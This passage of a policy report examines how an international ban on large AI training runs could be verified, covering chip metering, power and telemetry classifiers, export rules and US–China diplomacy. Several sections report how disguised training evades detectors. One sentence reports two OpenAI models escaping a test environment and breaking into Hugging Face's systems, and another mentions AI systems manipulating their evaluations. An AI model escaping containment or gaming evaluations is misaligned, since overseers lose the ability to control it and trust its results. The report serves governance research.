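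The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the cluster, but it can't directly stop the work. A company could still train a forbidden model inside the cluster and use it there. This might be acceptable if the treaty is meant to stop rivals from deploying stronger AI. If the training run itself is the danger, governments would also need taps between the chips or a reliable account of how the chips were used.

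Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared. A simulation of it handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100,000. Existing equipment has performed parts of the task at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

The design also depends on close physical monitoring, because a hidden cable or radio would make the gateway useless. Every repair is a chance to bring in new equipment, and failure rates from Meta's training of Llama 3 suggest that a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about five hardware failures a day. Harack and colleagues think an inspector might have to watch each replacement, so large sites would probably need resident inspectors even though most of the checking is automatic.

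Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that requires no access to code and much less recording. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to everything else. A model's text answers are small enough to send over the slow connections, but the groups couldn't exchange data quickly enough to train one large model together efficiently.

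Inspectors would need to check only the wiring and the slow links. A group of 128 H100s would take about 37 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. At that threshold, the method would prevent a violation while revealing almost nothing about lawful work. The same group would reach 10^24 FLOP in four and a half months, so under the draft treaty the groups would have to be much smaller, perhaps too small to run the largest models.

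### Building the checks into chips

An AI chip could also record its own computations. Nvidia's H100 already has a feature called confidential computing, which can run a program on encrypted data and confirm which program it ran. Two governments could use it to test a model without either seeing the other's secrets. Harack and colleagues think this could speed up verification on newer chips. But Nvidia didn't design the H100's version to withstand a sophisticated physical attack, and a state that owns the chips has as much time as it wants to attempt one.

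Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to put speed before security, and they can't repair hardware flaws after selling the chips. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

New hardware features for verification would take years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware measures and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. One of these is a meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chip companies had started in April 2026, inspectors could begin relying on it sometime between late 2031 and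 2034.

Engineers could build such a meter in several ways. Adapting the performance counters already in chips would be cheapest, but owners can access those counters through the chip's software. Another proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1 percent of an H100. A third would put a separate security processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of this in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think devices elsewhere in the data centre might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy.

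Ansari argues that governments need only require that tampering with a chip leave traces inspectors can find, as with IAEA seals. This is more realistic than requiring chips nobody can tamper with, but inspectors would have to examine a sample of the chips in person.

Some proposed chips would also work only with a licence that inspectors regularly renewed. A hidden data centre would shut down when its licences expired. But whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's computing in a dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest that each state could issue its own licences while inspectors watched, so that inspectors would learn of every active chip without being able to disable it.

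### Chips outside the declared sites

Recording devices and neutral facilities work only for chips that inspectors have been told about. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not include any search for hidden chips. The other researchers all propose ways to find them, and these searches are considerably broader than the checks at known sites.

Shavit would keep a directory of chip owners and, like the draft treaty, track chips from the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Random inspections would confirm that owners still had the chips listed under their names. Shavit would exempt personal computers, and perhaps the few individuals who buy data-centre chips. He accepts that, with older chips outside the directory, inspectors could reliably detect only training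 runs above a certain size.

Baker and colleagues also start by tracking chips from the factory. They treat satellite images and visits to suspicious buildings as supplements, because a state could hide a data centre underground or under water. Hiding it might create other evidence, however. For example, few companies have built underwater data centres, so a state that hired one would give more people a chance to report the project.

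Harack and colleagues rely on national intelligence to check whether declarations are complete. They also suggest that a state could submit details of its electricity grid to a neutral facility, where a computer would compare them with a rival's estimates and look for large unexplained loads. Neither side would see the other's data, but a cleverly worded query might still reveal the location of important power users or how much a rival's spies already know.

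The confidential designs greatly reduce how deeply inspectors need to look into a data centre, but do much less to reduce reporting or the search for undeclared sites. They may make a complete chip register more important, since a violator who can't cheat at a monitored data centre has more reason to use chips elsewhere. If developers can combine small data centres, as Harack and colleagues assume, many more sites would need recording devices and visits.

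Baker and colleagues don't expect these measures to enforce a fixed limit forever, because chips and training methods keep improving. They would use verification mainly to give governments time to understand the newest AI systems and prepare defences before those systems spread. If that took too long, they say, states could slow progress by restricting chip production and perhaps large experiments on new training methods, as the draft treaty would.

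## Experiments in telling training from other computing

The confidential designs require companies to keep records of nearly everything their chips compute. Inspectors would need fewer records if they could tell from a chip's power use or temperature that it was only running finished models. Researchers call this workload classification, and experiments in 2026 showed that it works well on small numbers of chips. Training produces a pattern that an inspector can recognise without seeing the model or its data. However, some of these signals can reveal how the model is built.

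### The chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips have built-in sensors that operators use to keep them running properly. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of the sensors' readings once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data entered and left the chip. None of these readings contains a model's parameters, its training data or a user's question.

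Training affects these readings because it involves more steps than inference. After passing data through the model, the chip works backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. An operator can slow down or spread out this extra work, but cannot train the model without it.

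Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics processor to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 ran finished AI models, and 185 did other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used part of the data to build a classifier, a program that sorts runs into training and everything else, and tested it on the rest.

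With 30 seconds of readings, the classifier was 98.2 percent accurate. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of the training and misclassified 3.06 percent of the other work as training. Five seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy. When the researchers left one chip model out of the data and then tested the classifier on that model, accuracy stayed above 99 percent. A simpler test, based on how much calculation a job does for each piece of data it fetches from memory, would have failed, because 35 percent of 286 non-training jobs fell within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore needs data on how the readings change over time.

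Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as other kinds of computing. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds and improved the classifier after each round. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its training data. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips together. In the hardest tests, where the evader had studied the classifier's inner workings, detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

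Inspectors would therefore want to keep their classifier secret and update it often. Secrecy would be awkward in a treaty between rivals, because a company facing inspection over an alarm will want to know how the software produced it.

These results also depend on the readings being genuine. A data centre's operator controls the software that reports them, and could forge readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware prevents this, that the chip signs its readings so nobody can replace them on the way to the inspector, and that nobody can alter the classifier. Today's chips don't provide these guarantees, so a government could not yet rely on the method to check another government's data centres. A cloud company could use it on its own customers sooner, because a customer who rents a chip usually controls only the programs running on it.

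### Probes on the power supply

An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the electricity a chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and took about 10 million measurements a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even when tested on language models it had not been trained on.

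Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises. When the classifier had no examples of the disguise being tested, it caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in current when a chip updates the model's parameters raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in the four models for which they report the slowdown, so a violator would need more chips or more time.

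In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same type of chip but recorded the work an operator had declared (reading users' prompts, generating answers and standing idle) and had software raise an alarm at anything else. The software was not taught what training looks like and needed no examples of cheating, so unfamiliar ways of disguising training were less of a problem.

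Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. Half of the new alarms came within three seconds. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It raised none during declared inference, but the test included less than half an hour of it, so the result is consistent with a true rate of up to six false alarms an hour.

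An alarm in this system indicates undeclared work, which may have nothing to do with training. When the chip did non-AI work that Kimpson had left out of the declaration, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time. Operators would therefore have to declare every kind of job they run and let inspectors supervise recordings of each kind. The recordings would have to cover several days, because in one check the system flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days when its reference came from a single day. The method reveals little about any particular job, but it requires much more reporting than one might expect for a ban on large training runs.

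Kimpson also applied Gargiulo and Kulp's method to his own recordings. The version of their classifier that had learned from examples of disguised training labelled all of his prompt-reading as training. The version without those examples mislabelled only 2.4 percent of it, but completely missed one run of hidden training. A classifier that performs well in one laboratory may therefore flag innocent operators elsewhere, and making it harder to evade can increase these false alarms.

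### What monitoring would cost to run

Neither the built-in readings nor a clamp on a cable noticeably slows a chip. But Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, an earlier method for identifying kinds of inference, adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a job's running time. WAVE relies on a profiler, a tool programmers use to examine software in detail. At the lower figure, a one-hour job would take 13 hours, so nobody could run the profiler continuously in a working data centre.

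Probes have other drawbacks. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would need physical access to the chips and probably a constant presence on site. A site with 100,000 chips might need as many probes, since neither study tested one probe on several chips. At Kimpson's sampling rate, one probe produces about 35 gigabytes of data a day, or about 345 terabytes for 10,000 probes. A small computer beside each probe could discard most of this, because his software needs only 25 numbers for each five-second window.

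One meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be much cheaper. In a large training run, thousands of chips stop calculating at the same moment to exchange results, roughly once a second, and their power use drops by about 30 percent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that looks for this rhythm, even if its speed varies. The meter would need to take only about two readings a second.

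The researchers tested the software on simulated data because companies keep measurements of this kind secret. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in a five-minute window, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They based their model of training on published measurements, but they built the model of inference themselves and had not compared it with a real data centre.

| Method | What inspectors would need | Largest test |
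|---|---|---|
| Built-in readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Tamper-proof readings from every chip | 8 chips |
| Current probe with a classifier (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Access to each chip's power cable | 1 chip |
| Current probe with recordings of declared work (Kimpson) | The same access, and supervised recordings of every kind of job | 1 chip |
| Power meter for a whole site (Kimpson and colleagues) | A secure meter on the site's power supply | Simulation only |

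### How many innocent operators would inspectors visit?

When violations are rare, even a 3 percent false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 clusters, one of which is being used for banned training. If they test each cluster once and visit every one that triggers an alarm, they will probably catch the violation, but they will also visit about 30 of the 999 compliant clusters.

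If *p* is the share of clusters that are cheating, *d* the chance that the test flags a cheat and *f* the chance that it flags an innocent cluster, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

*P* = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose 0.1 percent of runs are training (*p* = 0.001), and the classifier flags 98.9 percent of training runs (*d* = 0.989) and 3 percent of other runs (*f* = 0.03). Only about 3 percent of its alarms would then be genuine. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, 97 percent of the alarms were genuine, because most of their runs were training. The classifier would be equally accurate in both cases, but an inspector would have much less reason to believe any particular alarm when training is rare.

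Repeating the test could greatly reduce false alarms. If the errors were independent, only about one innocent cluster would fail twice in a row, and the chance that any would fail three times in a row would be less than 3 percent. An undisguised violator would fail all three tests about 97 percent of the time. But if a disguise reduced the classifier's chance of detecting a violator to 43 percent per test, that violator would fail all three only 8 percent of the time.

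The errors would often not be independent, because an innocent company whose normal work resembles training will trigger the alarm repeatedly, as the prompt-reading workload did in Kimpson and colleagues' experiment. They list several harmless loads that could cause false alarms at a site meter, including servers that only read prompts, large batches of inference, repetitive non-AI programs and the chips' own power management. Repeating the test removes random errors but not these, which inspectors would have to investigate and learn to recognise.

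Inspectors also need a rule for combining readings, because a day has 2,880 half-minute windows and a 3 percent error rate would produce about 86 false alarms a day at every innocent cluster. The site-meter software adds up the evidence from successive five-minute windows and raises an alarm only when the total becomes very unlikely for an innocent site. In the simulation, this happened on 3 of 2,000 innocent days. At that rate, inspectors would visit one or two innocent clusters instead of 30. The software caught 87 percent of training runs within a day even when they used the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found. In a small experiment, that disguise increased the computing needed for training by 93 percent. But the low false-alarm rate assumes that errors in different windows are independent at innocent sites, which may not be true in practice if a site runs the same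 unusual job for weeks.

The example with 1,000 clusters also assumes that an error rate for half-minute windows on at most eight chips applies to whole clusters, which may have thousands of chips, and that every alarm leads to a visit. Inspectors could instead begin by asking for an explanation or records. They could also raise the classifier's threshold for an alarm, which would reduce false alarms but let more violators escape.

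The most doubtful assumption is that clusters complying with the ban do no training. A narrow ban would still allow smaller training runs, so the method could correctly detect training where there was no violation. It would therefore be most useful at data centres that have declared that they only run finished models.

### What else the signals reveal

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because the classifier has no access to a model or its data. But other researchers have learned about models from similar readings. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded the power and temperature of an Nvidia chip about seven times a second for two minutes while it ran one of eight well-known language models. Their software identified which of four model families it belonged to with an average accuracy of 89 percent. In the two families they examined more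 closely, it also distinguished every version by its number of layers or attention heads, basic features of a model's design.

The software only had to choose from a short list of public models, and a secret model with an unfamiliar design would be harder to identify. Even so, an attacker could use the information. Chaudhuri and colleagues knew the layers and attention heads of a translation model and built a substitute that produced very similar translations.

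Nvidia responded that customers should turn these built-in readings off for sensitive work, including confidential computing. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing could speed up verification. Inspectors who relied on the readings would want them on in the same data centres where Nvidia recommends turning them off.

Faster measurements can reveal more. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held a probe close to a small Nvidia chip and recovered parameters of a simple image-recognition model from its electromagnetic signals. They also detected signals related to a language model's parameters from a metre away, through glass. This is far from copying a leading model, which has billions of parameters or more, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew what data went into the model. Gargiulo and Kulp mention other work that used physical signals to reconstruct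 users' text, so such measurements could expose users' private information as well as a company's trade secrets.

A treaty could reduce this exposure by limiting how many measurements inspectors may take per second. Horvath and colleagues took 20 billion a second, while Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was almost 95 percent accurate with about 38,000. Such a limit would probably protect a model's parameters better than its general design, which Chaudhuri and colleagues could infer from only seven readings a second. Inspectors could also analyse the signals inside the data centre and take away only the alarms, but both governments would have to trust the device doing the analysis. A meter for a whole site would probably reveal less about any one model, because it combines the power use of many chips.

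Measurements detailed enough to expose a well-disguised violation may also give a rival valuable information about lawful work, as with the military inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### The kind of job and the size of a run

None of the experiments used a cluster close in size to those that train leading models. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and the two probe studies used one. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Larger runs may be easier to recognise because more chips have to exchange data in step, but nobody had shown this with measurements from a real data centre. Ansari also warns that training and inference may become more alike, and so harder to tell apart.

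These methods would also do little to find a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the data traffic most characteristic of training stays on a site's internal network, where an outside observer can't see it.

Even a classifier that detected training perfectly could not distinguish a lawful run of 10^23 FLOP from one week of a run that will reach 10^27. Estimating a run's total computation from its electricity use is also difficult, because the energy needed for one operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured a 25-fold range on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, depending mainly on how the chip represents numbers and what data it processes.

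Researchers calculated how much hidden computing an inspector could not rule out using a power meter and the operator's declaration of how much work the chip did and in what number format. In one test, they hid computing equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity, and the calculated upper limit was 116 percent. The limit can exceed 100 percent because the chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind used to define its capacity. The limit fell to 5.9 percent when they added several checks and assumptions. For example, inspectors would have to repeat the declared work on their own chips and know how fast the monitored chip was running. There is no ready method for checking that speed independently.

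These percentages come from single chips and may not apply to a whole data centre. If they did, 5.9 percent of a site with 10,000 H100s would equal 590 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would take more than five years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but less than three weeks to reach the draft treaty's threshold of 10^24. With 41 percent of the site's capacity, a violator could reach 10^26 in about nine months and 10^24 in about three days. Inspectors would therefore still need records of the work at sites that train permitted models, especially under a low threshold.

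## What governments and AI companies have accepted so far

No government has let foreign inspectors attach probes to its AI chips or record its data-centre traffic. Most of the monitoring that governments require comes from American attempts to keep advanced chips away from China, and AI companies have added some voluntary checks. These measures give some idea of what companies will tolerate and how a rival government reacts, although nobody designed them to verify a training ban.

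### Checking where exported chips are

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the rules. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to show whether anybody has diverted them to a forbidden country. Companies could be told to use inspections, written assurances or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

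In the last of these methods, a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back after *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow answer proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. The chip needs a secret key to sign its answer, or another machine near the server could reply for it. The check reveals nothing about what the chip is computing.

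The bill would still create a kind of register. Under the Senate version, the Commerce Department could keep records of where exported chips are and who has them, and exporters would have to report chips that had moved or been tampered with, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House version, in an amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026), covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Neither version targets chips that stay in the United States, which a treaty with China would have to cover.

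Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act in November 2026, as a possible part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the House committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring short notice, so a smuggler might be able to prepare for them. Inspections are also only one of the options from which the Commerce Department would choose. The Senate has separately passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers for information about chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). That bill would not add any equipment to data centres.

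Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises another objection, that built-in location checks could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that checks based on response times protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. Response times alone reveal very little, but a permanent record of who holds each chip reveals more.

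China reacted to the American proposals for location checks before they became law. In July 2025 its internet regulator cited them when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, contained hidden functions for tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such "backdoors" and argued publicly that adding them would help hackers. Chinese officials had little reason to welcome a check that an American company would operate to enforce American export rules. A treaty could give both governments the right to examine the mechanism, but Chinese engineers would still have to confirm for themselves that a foreign chip had no hidden functions.

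By December 2026 Nvidia had accepted some location checking. It announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The announcement came just before Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and the company's sales to Megaspeed, a firm in Singapore. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but maintained that the company had not known. If Huang is right, even the manufacturer could lose track of chips after the first sale, so sales records alone would make an unreliable register.

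### Identifying cloud customers

A company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. The Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet did not count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore legally use chips abroad that needed a licence to be shipped to China.

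President Biden's October 2023 order on AI tried to make this kind of customer visible by telling American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also required reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at peak speed, according to Ansari. The Commerce Department published draft rules on customer identification in January 2024, and President Trump revoked the order a year later. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting was workable, but nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies had a reason to lie. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain relied on developers' own figures for the size of their training runs and had no independent technical way to check them.

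A different rule from the Trump administration took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies even though the government is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

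The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed in the draft superintelligence treaty, that many chips would take four years to perform 10^26 FLOP but 15 days to perform 10^24.

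The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres to find out who ultimately owns or controls their customers. An operator can't tell which customers have a Chinese parent company without checking the others too, so a restriction on a fairly small group requires checks on many more. The rule also applies well beyond the United States. Nscale, a London company, will need an American licence to keep renting chips in Norway and Iceland to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Faisal's *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

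The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Applying the exemption requires knowing what the customer is computing as well as who the customer is. A training ban that exempted inference would create the same difficulty on a larger scale.

A customer could also divide its work among several cloud companies. The American rule adds up computing across data centres that are linked to work as one, but a customer with 700 chips at each of ten unconnected companies might stay under the limit at all of them. Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a training threshold, without looking at code or data. That would catch a large customer at one company, but the companies would have to share their customer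 records to catch one who used ten.

### Proposals to slow AI development

AI companies have begun to ask for ways to check each other. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published research arguing that AI was already writing most of its new code and that the world lacked the tools to pace the acceleration this might cause. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

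The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down. One policy expert who had spoken to many of the signatories said they wanted to be able to slow down, with help from a third party, if it became necessary. The signatories endorsed work on verification in general, which is much easier than agreeing to a particular inspection.

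The statement followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, and Amodei published an essay on how to slow AI development. He asked leading companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so that they could monitor safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

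Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China and other rivals by how hard they would be to reach. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models for dangerous abilities before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

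The ranking is by political difficulty, and even the easiest agreement would be hard to verify. A government could use a model on a handful of chips to help it make a biological weapon without anyone outside seeing. Tests before release would require access to finished models. To verify a speed limit, inspectors would have to measure how much of a company's progress came from its own AI systems, which they could hardly do without seeing its research. They couldn't use satellites to track improvements to a training method, as they could to count missile silos. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than any of these, at least if the threshold were high.

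Later in September, leading technology companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They agreed to work with external auditors who would check that their controls and monitoring worked. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the agreement, which President Trump called "morally binding", names no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private.

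### Watching a few companies

An evaluator with a company laptop could see research plans, budgets and job schedules, and might discover before a training run started that it was going to exceed a limit, which no power meter could do. Evaluators would observe only the staff of a few companies, and universities and small businesses would have nothing to report. But each company would have to trust the evaluators with nearly all its secrets.

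Evaluators inside all five leading developers would still miss the companies and governments that use the other 70 percent or so of the world's AI computing. Less than 0.1 percent of those chips would be enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. Most of their owners have neither the staff nor the wish to train a leading model, but a secret state project would have both. Evaluators who check safety practices might also not account for all the chips a developer uses, especially any it rents abroad.

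| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Before Congress | Whether exported chips are where they should be | Owners of chips in the United States and of Chinese-made chips |
| Nvidia's location tool | Required by Nvidia | Identity and location of chips at foreign neoclouds | American firms and other kinds of owner |
| Rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | Ownership of data centres' customers | Customers under the limit, or from countries the rule does not target |
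| Joint Commitment | Voluntary | Companies' controls and monitoring | Companies that did not sign |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety practices inside the company | Other developers, cloud customers and states |

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that evaluators inside companies do not settle doubts between rival states. Beijing would want to know whether an American company was continuing in secret, and would be unlikely to rely on an evaluator the company had chosen. It could ask to send its own people, but it is hard to imagine Washington letting Chinese officials carry Anthropic's laptops, or Beijing admitting Americans to DeepSeek on the same terms. Evaluators could still help with a treaty by first testing inspection methods at home, where the risk of espionage is lower.

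### The US–China talks

Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but each government would decide what to report.

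The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such promise in the written statements released after the talks.

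None of these announcements included inspections, chip registers or a limit on training. A promise about military decisions would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to see how an army's command systems worked in a crisis. The talks showed that both governments were willing to discuss AI risks at the highest level, which they would need to do before any treaty, but they provide no evidence of how much monitoring either would accept.

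### Declaring large runs in advance

Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before it began, without limiting their size. A large run would break the agreement only if it were undeclared or unmonitored. AI companies, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that show any tampering. A technical body under joint control would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for managed access when something looked wrong.

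Each government would gain warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks this could appeal to both if they expect the competition to continue and neither believes a small lead would last. But if one government expected a lead to bring lasting dominance, it would have good reason to hide its progress. The leading country might then refuse an agreement that the other would welcome.

A declaration requirement reduces the temptation to cheat, because a state can do the same training legally by announcing it and gains only surprise from secrecy. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a smaller gain from cheating would lower the minimum standard of monitoring, but the agreement would also bring smaller benefits because the race would continue.

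If companies had to declare large training runs, inspectors would still have to look for any hidden group of chips large enough for an undeclared run, just as they would under a ban with the same threshold. They would also receive sensitive information that a ban would not generate, because a rival would learn from each declaration when a company was about to train its next large model and roughly how big the model would be.

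Daley doubts that better monitoring technology would necessarily make agreement easier. He describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that finds a forbidden training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule or a country's chip shortage from the same records. A state also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored records using future AI systems.

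The experiments with chips' sensors support part of this argument, since similar readings can reveal both training and a model's design. China's suspicion of the H20 also shows that a government may treat a proposed check as a spying device before anyone has built it. But detecting more does not always require disclosing more, because a neutral facility could examine more of a company's records without telling inspectors anything more. Daley calls for this separation, which he names "filterability", and wants the inspected state to be able to confirm what inspectors have collected and kept. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven against a hostile state.

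The evidence that better monitoring leads to greater demands is weaker. In the 1980s the United States demanded to measure Soviet tests on site, which seems to fit, but officials who wanted to delay a complete test ban might have found other reasons if seismic instruments had been worse. Demands can also fall, as American demands did before the 1963 test ban. The dispute over chip tracking is closer to Daley's point that political actors use technical doubt. The industry publicly questioned whether a measure was feasible, while Nvidia, by Foster's account, privately said it was.

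Daley proposes that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades on methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban. Methods for AI would be needed much sooner. Daley also wants monitoring during training runs, because a report that arrives after someone has trained and copied the model would be too late to serve as a warning. That would require continuous access to large data centres, which governments have not yet offered each other.

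### Agreement between rivals

Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China could make a deal without trusting each other. They would agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when the signs appeared. The signs would include an unusual rise in computing, rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, and more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and would aim to make detection likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that keeping the agreement was the better choice.

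Her proposal avoids a permanent limit on AI, but it could need more intrusive monitoring than a limit on training. Inspectors might notice a large increase in computing from chip records and power use, but they would have to look inside a company to learn how much of its research AI was doing or how its models behaved in tests. A country could also argue that a warning sign had not appeared, whereas a FLOP threshold is a number both sides can check.

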